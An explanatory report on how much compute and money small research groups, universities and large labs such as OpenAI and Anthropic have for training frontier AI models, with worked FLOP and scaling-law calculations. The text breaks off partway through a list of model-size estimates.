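# What small research groups and large labs need in compute and capital to train frontier AI models

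## What a frontier training run is, and what counts as a small group

A frontier AI model is one at or near the best general capability available at a given date, however much compute it took to make. Large labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of these models, and each spends billions of dollars a year on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

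A team with a few thousand AI chips and a recipe that already works can do a single training run with about as much computing as went into models close to the frontier in early 2025. Continuing to compete with the best models is much harder, because the experiments before each run use more computing than the run itself, and competitors keep improving. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that greater efficiency probably cannot make up the difference for companies with a tenth of a leading lab's compute, and a small group has far less than that.

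### Chips, operations and powers of ten

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images, which requires a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, as does training a neural network. The specialised versions for AI cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A thousand of them therefore cost tens of millions, before the cost of a building, a network or electricity, so many small groups rent or share them. Rent is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. A team that runs 2,000 GPUs continuously for 90 days uses 4.3 million GPU-hours.

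A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used across all stages of its training, and it is the standard measure of a run's size. These totals have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Each step up in the exponent means ten times more, so 10²⁶ is a hundred times 10²⁴. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take the laptop 30,000 years.

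### How a model learns

A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that usually run into the billions, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), about 16 billion words of training text became 23 billion tokens, so a token was roughly seven tenths of a word.

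Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and some programming, because all of these help prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness what pretraining produces.

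Pretraining is scored by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A lower loss is better. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, expresses the same score as a number of equally likely choices. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

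After pretraining, a model can do little reliably except continue text. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a bug in a program, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Until about September 2024, most models took 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found that extra post-training improved reasoning models, which work through a problem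 at length before they answer, at least as much as extra pretraining did.

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and train further. A small group that starts from one of these open-weight models can skip most or all of the pretraining.

### Why computing power became the barrier

The loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues established this by training models with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities when the other two aren't limiting it: multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor shrinks the loss by a fixed factor. The exponent for compute is about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times more compute (2 to the power of 20). The exact numbers are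 specific to one dataset, and the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Those returns are poor but dependable. A lab could train a series of small models, extrapolate from their losses, and know roughly what loss a run a hundred times larger would reach before paying for it. Such a forecast is valuable because developers can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. The basic design of the models was public and much of the training text came from the open web, but a newcomer still had to obtain the chips.

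Skill still counted. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to check, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, and a developer who lets only N grow ends up paying mostly for the shortage of data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

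Chinchilla was built to test whether training a smaller model on more data would give better results for the same compute. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while the older Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Its final run needed no extra compute, but finding the better balance of model size and data took 400 smaller runs.

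Pretraining also keeps improving. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes these as confirmation that progress has not levelled off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the same data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Because the paper plots loss against date, it cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

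### The final run and the computing around it

The final run is the training run that produces the released model. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to make models. It covers the final run, the experiments and failed runs before it, and generating synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, press reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users.

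Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Both figures rest on press reports and are quite uncertain. Epoch AI uses a round figure of $200 million for the pretraining of GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. If these numbers are roughly right, that pretraining cost the equivalent of about 4 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute.

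Labs that follow the leaders can learn from researchers who change jobs or talk, and from simply knowing that something works. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. But followers still run many experiments of their own. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Even a lab that could copy a rival's model perfectly, starting on the day of its release, would need perhaps three months for the training run, and the rival would move on in the meantime. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, looks more promising. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

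A group that wants one good model can let others pay for most of the experiments if it accepts finishing later than they do, but it has to run many of its own if it wants to keep pace with them.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

People use "frontier" both for the models trained with the most compute and for the models that perform best. Regulators use compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government has since withdrawn. When legislators drafted the EU act, both meanings covered nearly the same models. Pretraining then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model.

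OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, because of improved post-training. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new reasoning techniques could give equal performance with the same post-training budget and only $20 million of pretraining, though this saving is a rough estimate and differs by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied those techniques to the bigger model, but competition left it too little time to run the extra experiments and gather the extra data. A cheaper final training run is still poor evidence that the whole programme was cheaper. GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because spending on experiments had grown.

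Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set performance records, according to Kaplan's post as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The strongest models may have taken more. The total includes post-training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The older Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

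Compute still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines thousands of public models and finds that, for most tasks, there is a stable upper limit on what a given compute budget can reliably achieve. Mathematical reasoning is the notable exception. But two teams with the same compute budget can end up with very different models, largely because of what they do after pretraining.

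Comparisons by compute, including those in the table, are also less reliable than the exponents make them look. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of the models considered in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) have no estimate at all.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Run or rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
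| 5.8 × 10²³ | Gopher, and Chinchilla on the same budget | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 (estimate) | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act line for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Kumar and Manning |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | OpenAI's o1 (speculative estimate) | Epoch AI |
| Under 10²⁶ | Most Claude models of 2026 | Radar Digital |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-5, had OpenAI kept to its earlier pattern of growth | Transformer |

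### Three sizes of small group

A small group here means a university group, institute or company with at most a few thousand GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to You's figures, which is about 800 times the budget of a group with $50 million a year. Part of Anthropic's money goes on serving customers, so this comparison somewhat overstates the gap, but not by enough to matter.

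The smallest kind of group is a professor's lab with a few GPUs. It cannot pretrain a large model in a reasonable time, but it can train small ones, adapt open-weight models, and study methods that others later use at scale.

A campus or institute cluster has from a few hundred to about 5,000 GPUs. The larger ones are similar in size to a start-up's, but many projects share them, and one team seldom gets a whole cluster for months. A team planning a run there needs to know its allocation, which can't be reliably estimated from the cluster's size.

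A start-up with a few thousand rented chips can put all of them on one job and perform between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in a few months, depending on the chips and how well the team uses them. The start-up is limited by cash, and failed runs and experiments come out of the same budget as the final run, so the team is tempted to experiment too little.

Plenty of useful work fits inside these limits. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) reports training costs from a few thousand dollars to a few tens of millions for models that do well in particular applications, in scientific fields or on efficiency. It objects to the word "frontier" because the term makes one very large general-purpose model look like the default choice. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable, since a team that needs to read scanned documents or analyse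 genomes may have no use for the best general model. It is of little help to a team that wants to compete with that model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fits none of the three sizes. It is a corporate lab backed by a hedge fund, and it had the use of a cluster of around 10,000 GPUs before it trained V3. People usually cite its V3 and R1 models as evidence that a small team can match the leaders cheaply. The final run for V3 used only about 2,000 GPUs, which a start-up could rent. DeepSeek's results are good evidence of what a final run of that size can achieve when the team has access to much more compute, but weaker evidence of what a team with only 2,000 GPUs could do.

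## How much computing power universities, small companies and large labs have

A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, as Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues found in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). If those GPUs are A100s, an older Nvidia model, their combined computing power is equivalent to about 1.25 Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

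H100 equivalents are a common way to add up fleets of different chips. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The A100 performs about 310 trillion, so it counts as 0.31. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as 1. The Blackwell chips in the newest university machines count as about 2.5. This measure doesn't include memory or the network between chips, which both matter in a large training run.

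Supercomputer rankings take more care to interpret because they use a test with 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower and more precise. Frontier, a US government machine, scores 1.35 exaflops on that test (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). Harvard's Kempner Institute reports 1.79 exaflops for a cluster with about a fifteenth of Frontier's H100 equivalents. That figure must assume less precise arithmetic.

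### What one researcher can use

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, most of them PhD students. The typical respondent could run four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could run four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Ten per cent had access to H100s, then the newest type. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

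The sample was small and the respondents volunteered through social media and word of mouth, but later counts from published papers agree with the results. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language technology. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median computing power rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, again equal to four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that stated how many GPUs they used, only 11.7 per cent used nine or more.

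Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four GPUs in papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. Papers tend to understate the hardware used. In 46 per cent of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check against the first author's own account, the first author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. The true median may therefore be somewhat above four.

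Researchers in poorer countries have much less computing power. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI researchers have enough for complex AI tasks, while the rest depend on limited free tools.

### Whole clusters and fleets

The cluster at Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs of four types, according to *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026). If each of its 192 RTX PRO 6000 chips counts as half an H100, the cluster is equivalent to about 950 H100s.

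The University of Texas at Austin announced in November 2025 that it had more than 5,000 GPUs (*UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*). According to the announcement, more than 4,000 of them are for Horizon, a national supercomputer that the university runs with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The university reserves a little over 1,000 for its own staff and students.

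*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a $45 million cluster of 760 GPUs at Texas A&M and the Frontier supercomputer, which is open to researchers from universities, companies and government. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed a plan for 10,000 H100s to serve all Swiss universities.

Small companies rarely publish how much computing power they rent, so the table includes a calculated example. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a company could rent about 3,000 H100s for three months, or about 760 for a year, for $20 million.

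The figures for large labs come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are estimates based on power capacity, financial filings and studies of data centres, and they include the chips used to serve customers. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Who | Chips | Date | H100 equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US liberal arts college | 4 RTX 3090s | 2024 | 0.3 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
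| Typical academic, one experiment | About 4, here taken as A100s | 2024 | 1.25 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Median language-technology paper | Equal to 4 A100s | 2025 | 1.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Texas A&M | 760 Hopper (H100 generation) | 2025 | 760 | Shu and colleagues |
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | 1,144 of four types | March 2026 | About 950 | John |
| UT Austin, own researchers | Over 1,000, type not stated | November 2025 | About 1,000 if H100s | UT Austin |
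| Start-up spending $20 million in three months | 3,000 rented H100s | Example | 3,000 | Calculation |
| Swiss universities, shared | 10,000 H100s | Planned in 2024 | 10,000 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Horizon, national machine in Texas | Over 4,000 Blackwells | November 2025 | About 10,000 | UT Austin |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 37,632 AMD MI250Xs | 2022 | About 14,600 | Shu and colleagues |
| SpaceXAI | Mixed | December 2025 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | Epoch AI |
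| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mixed | December 2025 | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Mixed | December 2025 | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed | December 2025 | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Mixed | December 2025 | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | Epoch AI |

The smallest of the five labs had about 40 times the computing power of Frontier, the largest research machine in the table. The lab figures are uncertain enough that the order of the top two labs could change, but this uncertainty hardly affects the gap between the labs and Frontier.

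### One project's share of a cluster

A rough estimate of what one project gets from a shared machine is

GPU-hours = N × T × u × s

where N is the number of GPUs, T is the number of hours in the period, u is the fraction of that time when the machine is working and available, and s is the project's share. Suppose 20 projects share 1,000 GPUs equally for 90 days (2,160 hours), and the machine is available 90 per cent of the time. Each project gets 1,000 × 2,160 × 0.9 ÷ 20 = 97,200 GPU-hours, equivalent to 45 GPUs running without a break. A start-up that rents 2,000 GPUs for the same 90 days gets 44 times as much.

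Some clusters let one project use a large block of GPUs. The Kempner Institute can reserve nearly 400 H200s for a single project while smaller jobs continue on its other chips. Over 90 days, that provides about 860,000 GPU-hours, nine times the equal share in the example. Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, says that elsewhere a project this large would usually keep everyone else off the machine for months.

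Queues and time limits reduce what a team can do with its computing hours. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. Many clusters also limit how long a job may run. With a three-day limit, a 12-day training run has to be split into four jobs. If each job waits two days in the queue, the run takes 20 days. The team also has to save the model's state before each job ends and reload it when the next one starts.

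In the same survey, 41 per cent of respondents said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. A single machine typically holds eight GPUs or fewer, which limits the size of the models these researchers can train, however large their cluster is.

### Public programmes and what they allocate

In the US, the NSF's ACCESS programme gives researchers time on national machines. It has several tiers, from small requests that are approved quickly to large ones that go through competitive review. Its current funding award ends in 2027. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a second programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

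The NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. It has awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for an operations centre that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* lists the centre's tasks, which include a national portal, user support and coordination between the organisations that already supply computing, but not chip purchases.

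The largest US commitment to academic computing is the NSF's $457 million over ten years for the Texas facility that houses Horizon. The machine went into production in 2026, according to *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, a Boston Consulting Group article by Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026). The article projects that four companies will spend $785 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, an average of about $540 million a day each. At that rate, one company would spend $457 million in less than a day, although the article says one of the largest cloud companies spends that much in "a matter of weeks".

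Some states also fund computing for researchers. New York's Empire AI has more than $500 million in public and private money and serves ten institutions, and California has started CalCompute. Utah's legislature put $15 million into a machine whose operator already serves more than 7,000 researchers, according to the University of Utah's *State-backed AI supercomputer set to expand research capacity across Utah this summer*. That is about $2,100 per researcher. In August 2026 the NSF announced a further $100 million for state and regional hubs.

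Programmes such as Empire AI and ACCESS publicise their budgets and numbers of users far more than the GPU-hours a single project receives. Empire AI has more than 120 projects, so an equal split would give each less than 1 per cent of the machine. The size of an ACCESS award depends on its tier. Before applying, a team planning a training run should ask how many GPU-hours the award includes, how many GPUs it can reserve at once, and how long each job can run.

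### Should governments fund computing at frontier scale?

One argument for more public computing is that it lets outsiders check what companies report. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its gains mainly to its training objective, but controlled experiments showed years later that the objective mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, they might have found this sooner.

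Researchers disagree about how much a lack of computing power holds academics back. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites one survey in which most academics did not feel primarily constrained by it, and other studies which found that unequal access limits their contribution to frontier research. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank, after adjusting for topic and other factors. Hao and colleagues also found that computing power correlates with citations, and they recommend shared, affordable facilities. Citation studies are weak evidence against public funding for computing, however, because they only cover published work and leave out experiments that nobody could afford to run.

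Cost is the stronger objection to public machines. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, a public machine with 100,000 H100 equivalents would cost $5 billion, 11 times the NSF's commitment in Texas, and would have less than a tenth of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Kothari and colleagues warn that a $100 million cluster could be obsolete within three years. Public machines also tend to serve researchers who already have the most resources. From 2014 to 2023, the leading research universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems, according to Allen and Taufer.

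Kothari and colleagues estimate that about ten universities worldwide could compete with the leading companies in building frontier models. The inventory gives little support for this, since even Horizon has less than 2 per cent of SpaceXAI's computing power and must serve researchers across the country. Public money would probably do more good if it were spent on machines with a few thousand GPUs, with several hundred at a time reserved for one project. Several hundred GPUs are enough for many controlled experiments, and few academics have access to that many now.

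### What the large labs spend and use

In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing at $16 billion in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Part of this money pays for serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

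Anthropic's stock market filing attributes $5.0 billion of its third-quarter costs to compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The company has therefore signed up for far more long-term capacity. Its commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

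A small company that rents GPUs for a few months buys in the same market as large labs, but with much less bargaining power. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent that year, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even so, the five labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the median estimates for the five labs add up to 38 per cent of that. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share is 51 per cent. OpenAI alone had roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

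Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies like these.

### How fast each sector is growing

Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grows by about 18 per cent a year at US universities, 43 per cent at national laboratories and 78 per cent in industry. At those rates, capacity would grow 2.3-fold at universities, 6-fold at national laboratories and 18-fold in industry over five years. Their industry category includes supercomputers at aerospace, energy and drug companies, so AI labs' capacity grows faster than 78 per cent a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, which would take universities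 17 years at 18 per cent a year.

A university's computing power tends to grow through occasional large purchases, so the average is a poor guide to any one campus. One purchase more than doubled the Kempner cluster's capacity in H100 equivalents, and Utah's new machine multiplies the university's capacity by 3.5. After such a purchase, a university may add little for several years, while the worldwide computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months.

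## Working out what a cluster can train

Two short formulas connect a cluster to the model it can produce. The first gives the arithmetic that a model needs:

FLOP needed = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters (the ones that process each token) and D is the number of training tokens. The second gives the arithmetic that a cluster supplies:

FLOP delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

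Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. A planner sets the number of operations the run needs equal to the number the cluster can perform, then solves for the unknown, which may be the size of the model, the number of chips or the number of days.

### Where the 6 comes from

Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 by counting operations. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token.

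The count leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. In a standard design, including that part raises the total by a fraction of about n/(12d), where n is the passage length in tokens and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a model with a width of 8,192, the increase is 4 per cent with passages of 4,096 tokens, but 133 per cent with passages of 131,072 tokens. Developers usually do most of their pretraining on shorter passages, where the count works well, but it can badly underestimate the compute needed to train on long documents or long chains of reasoning.

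The rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This is close to the 5.8 × 10²³ that its developers reported. For Gopher, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, which is 13 per cent too low. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, puts the constant between 5 and 8, depending on the type of network.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, or experts. *Hugging Carbon* therefore counts only the active parameters, which are those that every token uses plus those of the selected experts. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, needs a twentieth as much arithmetic per token as a trillion-parameter model without experts.

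People who train very small models should also check what a published parameter count includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, while the Chinchilla work counted all parameters. In a model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table has 39 million parameters and the rest of the network has 85 million. The difference is negligible in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

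### Three clusters for 100 days

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second on 16-bit numbers (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations), and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, one chip delivers

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A campus cluster of 500 H100s therefore delivers 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A start-up's cluster of 4,000 delivers 1.4 × 10²⁵, and a large lab that commits 100,000 to one run gets 3.4 × 10²⁶. These totals hold only if the whole cluster runs a single job for the full 100 days, which few campus clusters allow.

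Forty per cent utilisation is a good result, and a team's first large run may well fall short. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining at two Chinese companies. They chose a low range because they assume the companies use H800 chips, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links between chips. At those rates, 4,000 chips would deliver between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling utilisation increases the total as much as doubling the number of chips, and it often costs less.

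### Newer chips and lower precision

A current Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 petaFLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Four thousand of them running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation deliver 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times as much as the same number of H100s. A faster chip needs faster memory and a faster network to reach the same utilisation, so some teams will gain less.

Lower precision also gets more computation out of a chip. Training normally uses 16-bit numbers, but recent chips can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and take half the memory. On most chips this doubles the peak speed, while the number of operations the model needs stays the same. With 8-bit arithmetic, 4,000 H100s could perform up to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and 4,000 Blackwells up to 6.9 × 10²⁵.

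Real gains are less than double because some steps need the extra precision, and the time that chips spend waiting for data doesn't halve when the arithmetic gets faster. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 teraFLOP per second for 8-bit training on H800s, only about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure.

Precision also affects comparisons between models, because a FLOP total counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. One run of 10²⁶ FLOP can take twice as much chip time as another if they use different precisions. The difference can be larger on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, where 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit.

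### From a FLOP total to a model

The needed-FLOP formula has two unknowns, so the planner has to choose a ratio between tokens and parameters. With the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, and the formula becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120)

where C is the FLOP total. For the 4,000 H100s, C is 1.37 × 10²⁵, which gives about 340 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens. Because both grow with the square root of compute, a cluster four times as large trains a model only twice as big, on twice as much text.

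| Cluster, 100 days at 40% | Arithmetic | FLOP delivered | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 16-bit | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 120 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 4,000 H100s | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 340 billion | 6.8 trillion |
| 4,000 H100s | 8-bit, at best | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 480 billion | 9.5 trillion |
| 4,000 Blackwells | 16-bit | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 540 billion | 11 trillion |
| 4,000 Blackwells | 8-bit, at best | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 760 billion | 15 trillion |
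| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 trillion | 34 trillion |

Few small groups would build the 340-billion-parameter model, because it would be expensive to run afterwards. The same budget could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller model would probably have a somewhat higher loss, but it would need only about a fifth as much arithmetic for each answer. The team would also need to find 33 trillion tokens of decent text, or repeat some of the text it had.

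The ratio of 20 is only a starting point. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) estimates the best ratio from a series of small runs, and a team with unusual data would be wise to do the same. Its experiments also included a sweep over training settings, which took about as much compute as the runs used to measure the scaling law.

Mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models do. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, guesses that they need about 60 when an eighth of their parameters are active. At that ratio, 4,000 H100s could train a model with about 195 billion active parameters, and 1.6 trillion in total, on about 12 trillion tokens.

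### How far this is from current frontier runs

Until December 2026, outsiders generally assumed that the best models took well over 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 4,000 H100s would need ten years to match that run. Epoch AI also projected, from the trend at the time, that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The first to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025.

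There was little evidence of how much compute Anthropic used to train its models. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a plausible range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It marked its estimates for the later Claude Sonnet 4 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as speculative.

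Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including post-training. Many took considerably less. Outsiders had often guessed too high. Kaplan expects this to continue. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He reasons that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

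Nesov revised his estimates within hours, in a comment under backslashN's post. The changes can be checked with the first formula:

- He had guessed that the Opus 4 series used 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. That is 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he assumed was in 8-bit arithmetic on about 50,000 H100s.
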